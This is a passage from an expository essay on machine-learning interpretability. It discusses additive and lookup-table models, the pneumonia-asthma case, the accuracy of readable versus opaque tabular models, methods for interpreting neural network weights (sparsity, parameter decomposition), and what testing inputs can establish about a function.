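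The drawback is the number of parameters. With two grid points per input, a table with D inputs has 2^D parameters, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and 65,536 for sixteen, the most in the paper's case studies. A table with twenty inputs has over a million, though a computer can evaluate it in two microseconds. Each parameter has a clear meaning, but nobody could read them all, so the person is in effect back to having the complete table of a yes-or-no function.

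### Weights on inputs that move together

A weight can be easy to misread even in a small model. Lipton warns that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

The following invented figures reproduce the effect. Of 1,000 old people, 800 have had the vaccine, and of 1,000 young people, 200 have. Flu strikes 20% of the vaccinated old people and 25% of the unvaccinated ones, and 5% of the vaccinated young people and 10% of the unvaccinated ones. A linear model whose only input is vaccination (1 or 0) will learn

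risk = 13% + 4% × vaccinated,

because most vaccinated people are old. If age is also an input, the model will learn

risk = 10% − 5% × vaccinated + 15% × old.

Räz accepts that this is a real problem, but replies that it concerns using a model to understand the world, not understanding the model's function. That seems right in this case. The two formulas are different functions, and each weight correctly describes the function it belongs to. The first model does output a higher risk for vaccinated people, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the vaccine causes flu. Räz gives the same reply to the complaint that a slight change in the training data can produce a quite different tree.

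The reply is less convincing when two inputs never differ in the data. Suppose a dataset records the area of each flat twice, as x₁ and x₂. Then 3x₁ + 2x₂, 5x₁ and 105x₁ − 100x₂ agree on every case seen. The weight on x₂ is 2, 0 or −100, and the fit to the data gives no reason to prefer one of these models. Someone who reads the last one will say that the output falls steeply as x₂ rises. This is true of the function defined on all pairs of numbers, but on the input distribution x₂ never rises alone, and the output rises by 5 whenever both inputs rise by 1.

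This is a problem for understanding the function itself, because the individual weights describe its behaviour only on inputs that never occur. The weights can instead be described jointly. They add up to 5 in all three models, and that sum determines the output for every case in the input distribution. The separate weights affect the output only if the two inputs differ, perhaps because of a typing error. If x₁ is 70 and x₂ is 71, the three outputs are 352, 350 and 250. Real inputs are rarely exactly equal, but many are strongly correlated, and the same caution about reading weights separately applies to them to a lesser degree.

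### The pneumonia model

The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a lower risk is the best-known case of someone reading a misleading effect from a model's parameters. In the mid-1990s, a large US project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

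A less accurate system learned readable rules, including one under which asthma lowered the risk. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned this too. They could have corrected this error, but they could not tell what else needed correcting, so they chose logistic regression.

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to data from the project on 14,199 patients. They trained an additive model with a curve for each of 46 inputs and ten pairwise interactions, which they drew as heat maps. The curves add up to a score s, and the predicted probability of death is

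p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A patient at the average risk of roughly 10% has a score of about −2.2. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises that risk to at least 23%. One point would raise a 50% risk to 73%. A given feature value therefore adds the same amount to every patient's score, but the change in probability depends on the patient's starting risk.

The curve for asthma showed the same misleading effect as the 1990s rule. Anyone can remove the effect by deleting the curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. They suspect the cause is the same, because these patients also get earlier and more aggressive care. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either effect. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical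 Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, the neural network had probably learned the chest pain effect too, but nobody knew because the rule-based system had produced no rule about it.

Some of the other curves show how far people can trust what they read. The predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. These jumps are certainly part of the function, since they are in the curve, but Caruana and colleagues can't say whether they reflect retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or random features of the data. For heart rate, staff had entered 0 for 91% of patients, meaning that the rate was normal or not measured, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The model still has a curve over that range, so a hospital that began to record normal heart rates would be relying on a part of the function that no data had shaped.

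People may want to change the model's curves even when the curves aren't wrong. Caruana (2022) argues in a set of slides that the same pneumonia model is good for a health insurer, which wants to predict patients' outcomes under the usual care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. This supports Räz's distinction, because both users read the function the same way and disagree only about what it is good for.

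Deleting a curve may not remove all of an input's effect, because other inputs can carry the same information. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained a similar additive model to identify people who had had a heart attack. With a single cut-off for everyone, the share of heart attacks it detected was on average 12.8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap only to 4.3 points, and they attribute the remaining gap to other inputs acting as proxies. The gap fell to 1.0 point when they also adjusted the baseline score for each sex. So a person can read an input's direct effect from its curve, but also needs the data to see how the outputs differ between groups.

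A person can read every curve in a model with 56 terms, but the second model in the paper by Caruana and colleagues has 4,456. It uses 3,956 inputs to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Looking through all its plots at one minute each would take about 74 hours, so the researchers instead examined three patients and sorted the terms by how much each added to that patient's risk. They estimate that often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient.

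They say that people can fully understand this model both for individual patients and as a whole. The claim about the whole model seems too generous, since local methods can also explain three predictions of an opaque model. Unlike a neural network, an additive model still lets a person find the effect of one drug by looking up its curve (and any interactions that include it) and ignoring the rest. But answering questions about the whole score, such as which kinds of patient the model rates above 50%, requires considering thousands of curves together. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says people can handle seven things at once, plus or minus two, and the eight coefficients in the apartment-price experiments already seemed to overwhelm people.

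### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a "myth" that people must always give up accuracy to get a model they can interpret. Her claim concerns structured data, meaning tables in which the columns are naturally meaningful. She says there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complex models and much simpler ones after someone has prepared this data well.

COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes over 130 factors. Rudin reports that a list of three rules is equally accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin also describes a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, in which different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed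 dataset. The researchers improved performance more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and processing it again.

It is easy to construct cases in which an additive model must lose accuracy. For any additive function of two yes-or-no inputs,

f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0),

because both sides contain the same values of f₁ and f₂. The XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, has 0 on the left and 2 on the right. If all four cases are equally common, the best that an additive model can do in terms of squared error is to output 0.5 every time. A pairwise term solves this, but the same problem returns if the output depends on whether an odd number of three inputs are 1. As *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) puts it, additive models lose performance on datasets dominated by high-order interactions, though they remain competitive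 on tables, particularly small ones. The dispute is therefore about how often real tables contain strong interactions of this kind.

The hospital studies support Rudin's position. On the pneumonia data, the additive model with pairwise terms had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than two ensembles of trees (0.846 and 0.849). On the readmission data, its AUC was 0.783, practically the same as the better ensemble's.

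Bin Tareaf and colleagues ran a larger and more recent test of ten kinds of model, using survey data on 442,067 people. They excluded two inputs that largely follow from a diagnosis of heart disease, such as having had a chest scan. All ten models had AUCs between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The additive model had an AUC of 0.8430, and plain logistic regression had 0.8405. Including the two inputs would have raised every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. The additive model made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the most accurate model, a neural network called TabICL, took 19 minutes.

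Other results go against the claim. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an additive model, and describes the difference as a real loss of accuracy. The additive model used splines, a kind of smooth curve, which may account for part of the gap. Caruana and colleagues found that splines missed detail in the pneumonia data and were not much more accurate than logistic regression.

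*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, selected from 1,053 because they represent real prediction tasks on tables. Models are rated the way chess players are, with an untuned random forest (an ensemble of trees) fixed at 1,000 points. When several versions of each model were tuned and combined, the best neural network scored 1,569 and the best boosted trees 1,532. The explainable boosting machine, a descendant of the pneumonia model, scored 1,292, compared with 1,201 for the tuned random forest and 919 for linear models.

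A difference of 277 points means that the neural network should beat the additive model on about 83% of datasets, but it doesn't measure by how much. Erickson and colleagues also compare each method's error with that of the best method on each dataset. On average, the best method's error was 14.4% lower than the additive model's and 6.4% lower than the neural network's. For yes-or-no tasks they measure error as 1 − AUC, so if the additive model had an AUC of 0.90, a 14.4% lower error would mean an AUC of about 0.914. Some users would gladly give up that improvement for a model they can read, but a bank with millions of loans might not.

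The opaque models have also improved since then. The newest are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new one without further training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one called TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, against 0.828 for boosted trees. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a TabArena result in which a later version did much better than tuned trees. But in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), a still newer version did better than boosted trees on four medical datasets and worse on four others. So an additive model that matches boosted trees may no longer match the best available model, though it did in the heart-attack study.

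Trying the wrong readable model can also make someone overestimate how much accuracy they must give up for interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the output was a number, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression usually did best. When it was a yes-or-no label, there was no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which method would do best. The study included no opaque models, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable one. But an analyst who tries only a decision tree, finds it inaccurate and switches to a neural network may have overlooked a readable model that would have done as well.

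Rudin could object that benchmarks use fixed datasets and so leave out the main advantage of a readable model, which is that it helps people notice problems and improve the data. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they did no such work on the inputs and that it could change the ranking. The objection is fair, but better data might help opaque models too. In the heart-attack study, removing the two inputs reduced every model's accuracy by about the same amount, so that change did not favour one kind of model. Preparing the inputs can also make a linear model harder to interpret. Lipton, as Räz reports, argues that linear models may need heavily engineered inputs to match complex ones, and a weight on an input that nobody understands is not very informative.

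Overall, the evidence supports what Rudin literally says, since on many tabular datasets a readable model loses little or no accuracy. It doesn't support the stronger claim that readable models are as accurate on average. Rudin doesn't make that claim, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) might encourage it by emphasizing how many real datasets have models that are both simple and accurate. Neither claim extends easily to photographs or text. A curve for the brightness of one pixel would be easy to plot, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether a photograph contains a cat, because the cat can appear anywhere in it.

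## Describing the weights of neural networks

Unlike a coefficient of the flat-price model, a single weight in a neural network rarely has a meaning that anyone can state, because its effect on the output depends on many other weights. Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, so some details of the weights make no difference to f.

### Different weights, same function

Many networks consist of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron multiplies its inputs x by its incoming weights w, adds a constant b, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If v is its outgoing weight, it adds v · max(0, w·x + b) to a unit in the next layer. Now multiply w and b by a positive number a, and divide v by a:

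(v/a) · max(0, aw·x + ab)

= (v/a) · a · max(0, w·x + b) = v · max(0, w·x + b).

Changing a neuron's incoming weight from 3 to 300 and its outgoing weight from 2 to 0.02 leaves the function f the same for every input, if the bias b changes to match. So you can't infer anything about f from the fact that a neuron has large incoming weights.

Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, also leaves the network's function unchanged, because the next layer adds up their outputs and the order of a sum doesn't matter. A layer of 50 neurons has 50!, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴, possible orders. Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, for which the rescaling isn't exact, but reordering their neurons still doesn't change what they compute.

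A useful description must therefore stay true under all these changes or start from a convention that rules them out, such as rescaling every neuron until its incoming weights have a total length of 1. For example, the product of the incoming and outgoing weights stays the same, since 3 × 2 and 300 × 0.02 are both 6. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) measures a neuron's contribution in roughly this way, by multiplying how strongly it reads an input by how strongly it affects an output. A description of which weights are zero also stays true under rescaling, because a zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

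### Neurons with several roles

Even with a convention in place, one unit may take part in several computations. A small network that Braun and colleagues study has to reproduce its five inputs after squeezing them through two hidden units. It computes

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W has two rows and five columns. Each column is an arrow in a plane, one for each input, and training often arranges the arrows as a regular pentagon.

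Suppose that each arrow has length 1.2, that b is −0.45 for every output, and that only the first input is on, with a value of 1. The first output is then 1.2² − 0.45 = 0.99. The neighbouring arrows are 72° away, so their outputs are 1.44 × 0.309 − 0.45, which is just below zero and becomes 0. The other two are further below zero and also become 0. The network can therefore store five inputs in two units, as long as few are on at once. If two neighbours are on, their outputs are each about 1.4 instead of 1.

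Researchers call this superposition. The first hidden unit receives all five inputs, with weights of perhaps 1.2, 0.37, −0.97, −0.97 and 0.37. Rotating the whole pentagon by any angle changes all these weights but leaves WᵀW and the function the same, so the 0.37 has no meaning on its own.

Neurons can share computations as well as storage. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs. The trained network spreads the work for each input across several neurons, each of which works on several inputs. This solution is better than using one neuron for each of the first 50 inputs and ignoring the rest.

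It is less clear how badly this affects real language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to re-express that activity as a combination of a few features. They use neurons to trace circuits, so some neurons evidently have roles that people can describe, though individual weights are harder to describe.

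### Training a network with few connections

One solution is to train a network with very few connections to describe. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the share they kept, usually over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about 1 weight in 1,000 left. They also zeroed about three-quarters of the activations, the numbers that pass between units.

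The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one, the model must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set, or "+=" if it is a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it alone. An optimiser chose which units to delete, and deleting a unit meant fixing its activation at its average over the training data. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which roughly means giving the right answer a probability of 86%. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers deleted only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task.

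The model is given code in which a string opens with a single or double quotation mark after a bracket, and it must close the string with the same mark. The circuit for this task has just 12 nodes and 9 connections.

1. Two neurons in an early layer read the opening mark. One is a quote detector, which is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
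2. A later attention head carries this information to the end of the text. An attention head gives each earlier position a key and a value, multiplies the keys by a query from the current position, and copies mostly the values whose keys score highest. Here the quote detector supplies the key and the other neuron supplies the value. The query is practically constant, so the head always looks for an opening mark.
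3. The head copies the value it finds there. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

This description of the parameters shows how the function behaves, at least on the inputs in the task, but it may not hold for all code. In the circuit as described, two earlier strings with different quotation marks would get equal attention and cancel out, so other parts of the network presumably help in longer programs. The circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, of the nodes keep the same meaning across the whole training distribution.

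The evidence is also limited because the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, taking about a day for each, and chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. They acknowledge that fixing deleted units at their averages is not a perfect test of whether a circuit reflects what the model does. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's "true computations", a doubt that the many circuits for XOR also raised.

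### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights without choosing a task in advance. They set one nonzero weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters. For one weight, the affected words cluster around verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted".

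To test a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. If L₀ is the normal loss, L₁ the loss without the weight, and L_R the loss with the weight restored where the rule applies, the rule's recovery is

1 − (L_R − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀).

For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it only where the rule applies leaves 0.0002 of that rise, the recovery is 80%. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, its opposite recovers at most 25%, and it applies to no more than half of the text, which excludes rules such as "always".

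| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that holds on new text |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on varied text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and about a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed, but most of their weights still failed. The test is also rather generous because it covers only when a weight matters. Someone can know that a weight matters near verbs of speech without knowing whether it makes a quotation mark more or less likely to follow.

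### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse networks ever to become as efficient as dense ones, because modern chips process solid blocks of numbers faster than scattered ones. Making a model sparser also makes it worse at prediction. Gao and colleagues improved prediction and made circuits smaller by widening the network without adding nonzero weights, but they struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

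This was still a problem in late 2026, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The models in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) are among the largest examples. They have about 416 million weights and learn to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. In the sparsest, 90% of the weights are zero, leaving about 42 million nonzero weights.

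A sparse model might help explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with simple maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and mapped that change to the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

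### Splitting trained weights into parts

A more direct approach to dense networks is to take the weights as they are and divide them into simpler parts. Braun and colleagues call their version attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD. They treat all the network's weights as one long list θ and look for lists P₁, …, P_C, each as long as θ, such that

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

There are endless ways to split a network's weights into parts, so the parts are trained to meet two further conditions. As few parts as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input, and each part should be as simple as possible, meaning that it involves few layers and few independent directions. The idea is that a network uses only some of what it has learned at any one time. If it stores the fact that the sky is blue, the weights responsible should matter for sentences about the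 sky and be safe to remove for others, even if those weights are scattered across several layers.

For the pentagon network, a good answer splits W into five matrices, each of which keeps one column of W and has zeros elsewhere. If only the first input is on, the first of these matrices alone gives an output of 1.44 − 0.45 = 0.99 for that input and 0 for the rest, as W does. Standard methods of factoring a matrix can find at most two parts, because W has only two rows.

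APD found the five parts. Their columns pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too short. In the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, it found one part for each function, but some parts also contained a bit of a second function. APD also worked only within a narrow range of settings. In particular, the researchers had to choose in advance how many parts should be active at a time, which nobody would know for a real network.

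Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed that requirement. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

A part uvᵀ turns an input x into (v·x)u, so it reads one combination of the inputs and writes in one direction. A small extra network estimates how much each part matters on the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the part by

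m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays intact, while a part with g = 0 may shrink by any amount. Training pushes the values of g down but penalises any change in the network's output, so g should stay high only for parts that the network needs.

SPD recovered the pentagon's columns, with lengths correct to within 1%, and worked on deeper toy networks where APD had failed. APD had divided the output weights of the 100-function network into about 100 parts, one for each function. SPD instead found 50 parts that were nearly always active together, which suggests that the matrix is really a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's error came from a badly chosen setting. A tidy set of parts may therefore reflect the method more than the network, and this is harder to notice when nobody knows the network's correct parts.

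### From toy networks to language models

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a stronger version, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal does the most damage. This matters because two parts can cancel each other out, in which case removing both changes nothing even though the network depends on each to offset the other.

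The researchers split all 24 weight matrices into parts, not counting those that convert words into numbers and back. About 10,000 parts were ever active, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. People can describe what many of the parts do. For example, two parts in an attention layer together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". The researchers also used their understanding of the parts to manually change the model's predictions about emotions.

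The parts reproduce the model only approximately. The right-hand column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss as the parts.

| Weights in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

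So the parts that VPD labels as unneeded still improve the predictions a little. The last figure sounds poor, but the only comparable one Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10%, for a method that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. A more serious problem is that a longer search for harmful combinations makes the outputs completely different from the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't survive every such attack, which seems reasonable, but it is unclear how much it should survive.

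A post about the work, *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Later results are less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried VPD on one matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four examples of text on which one part was active and one example on which a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For VPD's parts, the language model was right 37% of the time on GPT-2 small, 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B. For parts found by their own method, ASPD, the scores were 68%, 62% and 57%.

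ASPD links each part to a feature in the model's activations, and trains the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from instead of the output of the whole network. It drops VPD's requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. This makes the parts easier to label, but less clearly a description of the parameters. They describe what a matrix does to the activations that occur in practice, and may be wrong about what it does to other activations.

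These were the largest models that parameter decomposition had been applied to by late 2026, and the two largest had been only partly decomposed. Cao and colleagues did split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, into 442,368 parts, and used the parts to trace how the model does the task of naming the recipient. Deleting one pair of parts largely suppressed a step in that process. But even if every part were labelled perfectly, people could use the labels mainly to look up particular behaviours, as with the thousands of curves in the readmission model.

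### From a pattern to the function

A weight matrix can have a simple, accurate description that reveals little about the outputs. Suppose that a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has rank one, so that W = uvᵀ. Its million entries follow from just 2,000 numbers. If the rest of the network multiplies the result by a row of weights c, the function is

f(x) = c·Wx = (c·u)(v·x).

The reader can conclude that changes to x affect f only if they alter v·x, which is sometimes useful to know. But a second network with the same W and with −c in place of c gives the opposite output for every input. Periodic weights don't determine the function either. The network that adds modulo 113 begins by turning numbers into sines and cosines, but a network that subtracts could begin with the same matrix, because cos(w(a − b)) uses the same products of sines and cosines as cos(w(a + b)), with one sign changed.

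The size of a weight can be misleading too. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer that can finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". The researchers multiplied its matrices together to get the direct effect of every token on the score of every possible next token. The largest of these weights from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is a by-product of superposition. The network represents thousands of tokens in 256 channels, so some unrelated tokens end up pointing in similar directions.

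This weight does little harm because "utions" is so unlikely after "IN" anyway. If a weight adds a to the score of a token that has probability p, its effect on the model's predictions is roughly

½a²p(1 − p).

With a = 3 and p = 0.000001, this is 0.0000045. With a = 1 and p = 0.3, it is 0.105, more than 20,000 times as much. When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by their average effect on real text, "T" came first and "E" second, which makes sense. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect across the model raised the loss by only 0.01.

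Another unit in the same model responds to line breaks and barely depends on position in the text, even though its largest positive weights come from positions. Position also reaches the unit through the attention layer, and the two contributions add up to a roughly constant amount. A unit for Chinese text has large weights for Chinese characters, as one would expect, but a reader can't tell from the weights alone which large weights are misleading. Sparse training at least avoids the stray connections, which is its main advantage according to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

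To understand f from a pattern in part of the network's weights, a reader also needs to know what the numbers entering that part stand for, how its result reaches the output, and what the other parts add or cancel on the input distribution. The reader should then be able to predict something about f that they did not use to find the pattern.

Gao and colleagues explained how a circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the model outputs two brackets if the average is above it. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the text so far is 10 tokens long. A nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2, so the model outputs two brackets, while a flat list has an average of 0.1 and gets one.

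Anyone who knows that the model takes an average can see how to fool it. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should close only one bracket. If a comment before the flat list contains a stray opening bracket, the average rises to 2/12, or about 0.17, and the model should close two. Both tricks worked when the researchers tried them on the full network. Their account was good enough to predict mistakes that nobody had seen, even though it left out 48 neurons and 11 attention channels. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability, whose weights the researchers had not interpreted.

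## Learning what a function does by trying inputs

Gao and colleagues used their knowledge of the weights to choose lists they expected the network to get wrong, but they still had to run it on those lists to check. People can also try inputs without knowing anything about the weights.

This is exploration of behaviour. A person sees only the outputs they ask for, while most interesting claims about a function also cover inputs they never try. Let H be the set of functions that the person has not ruled out before starting. Trials of the inputs x₁, …, xₙ settle a claim about f if the claim is true of every function h in H with the same results, that is, with

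h(x₁) = f(x₁), …, h(xₙ) = f(xₙ).

A model meets the criterion to the extent that a person can settle claims about f on the input distribution, or at least find good evidence for them, by trying a manageable number of inputs. If H contains every possible function, the person can't settle anything about untried inputs this way without some prior reason to think f is of a particular kind.

### Counting the trials for 20 inputs

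Suppose f has 20 inputs, each 0 (off) or 1 (on), and outputs a number. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of inputs. If f could be any function, a person has to try every combination, because even after 1,048,575 trials the last output could be anything.

Now suppose the person knows that f is additive. With inputs of 0 or 1, every additive function has the form

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a₂₀x₂₀.

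A trial with every input off gives a₀, and a trial with only xᵢ on gives a₀ + aᵢ. After 21 trials, the person knows all the coefficients and can work out the other 1,048,555 outputs.

If pairs of inputs can interact, the formula also has a term aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ for each of the 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. The person can find each coefficient by turning on both inputs in the pair. If the output is 10 with everything off, 13 with only x₁ on, 14 with only x₂ on and 20 with both on, then a₁₂ = 20 − 13 − 14 + 10 = 3. Interactions among three inputs add another 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 terms, whose coefficients the person can find in the same way.

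| Most inputs that interact | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (additive) | 1 + 20 = 21 |
| 2 | 21 + 190 = 211 |
| 3 | 211 + 1,140 = 1,351 |
| 20 (any function) | 1,048,576 |

Choosing the inputs more cleverly cannot reduce these numbers. Each trial gives one linear equation in the coefficients, so 210 trials cannot determine 211 unknown coefficients. Some function of the same form is zero on all 210 tried inputs but not everywhere, and adding it to f gives a different function with the same results on those inputs. Fewer trials can be enough only if the person knows something more about f, for example that most of its coefficients are zero.

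The counts also assume exact outputs. If the model rounds to two decimal places, each result may be off by up to 0.005. The additive prediction for all 20 inputs on is the sum of the 20 single-input results minus 19a₀, so its error could reach 39 × 0.005 = 0.195. With pairwise interactions, the same calculation gives a possible error of 3.6. Trials that turn on about half the inputs at a time give much smaller errors. For an additive function, 24 well-chosen trials of this kind keep the error below 0.03.

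### A single exception

Now suppose that f is additive except for one combination of inputs, where its output is completely different. Unless that combination is among the 21 trials, the person will find the right coefficients but see no sign of the exception. Trying 1,000 more combinations at random gives about a 0.1% chance of finding it, and a 50% chance takes 524,288 trials.

Whether this matters depends on the input distribution and the consequences of an error. If all combinations are equally common, the additive account is right 99.9999% of the time. But someone may have put the exception there deliberately, like a password, or it may be the one case where a wrong output kills a patient.

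Random trials are much better at supporting claims about how often an account is wrong. Suppose a person draws 300 inputs from the input distribution and the account is right about all of them. If it were wrong on 1% of inputs or more, the probability of this would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The person can therefore be fairly confident that δ, the share of inputs on which the account is wrong, is below 1%. This method works for any function with any number of inputs. It can also expose a false assumption that f is additive, as long as interactions affect more than a tiny share of cases. But it doesn't show where the remaining mistakes are.

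### Monotonicity and bounds on slope

A person can learn much more from each trial if they know which way the output moves when an input rises. A function is monotonically increasing in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a used car, whose estimated value should never rise with its mileage.

In the flat-price model, the price never falls as area increases and never rises as age increases. Someone who knows only this can try a 40-year-old flat of 50 square metres and a 10-year-old flat of 80 square metres. The outputs are 184,000 and 286,000, so any flat between these two in both area and age must get a price between those figures.

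If an increasing function has 20 yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, one trial can reveal its output for many combinations of inputs. For example, if the output is "yes" with only three inputs on, it is also "yes" for all 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations that include those three. But learning the whole function can still take a huge number of trials. There are 184,756 combinations with exactly ten inputs on, and none of them includes another. So a function that outputs "no" when fewer than ten inputs are on and "yes" when more than ten are on is increasing whatever it outputs for those combinations. A person would have to try all of them to know the function completely.

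People can't establish monotonicity from a few trials either, so they usually have to rely on whoever built the model to guarantee it. Gupta and colleagues do this by constraining the entries of their look-up tables during training, which makes the function monotonic for every input. Some other methods only penalise violations at sampled points, so the function may still violate monotonicity elsewhere. Even with this constraint, Gupta and colleagues' models were about as accurate as random forests.

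*MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) argues that complex models are hard to interpret because their inputs interact, and that monotonicity lets people reason about one input independently of the rest. This is true of the direction of an input's effect but not of its size. If f = x₁x₂ and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, raising x₁ never lowers the output, but the increase is proportional to x₂. The paper's network is also guaranteed to be monotonic only in the features of a hidden layer, which are unrestricted functions of the inputs, so people can't rely on the guarantee when they change an original input.

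A limit on how steep the function is also lets one trial cover its neighbours. Suppose that the output never changes by more than L times the largest change in any input:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · maxᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ′|.

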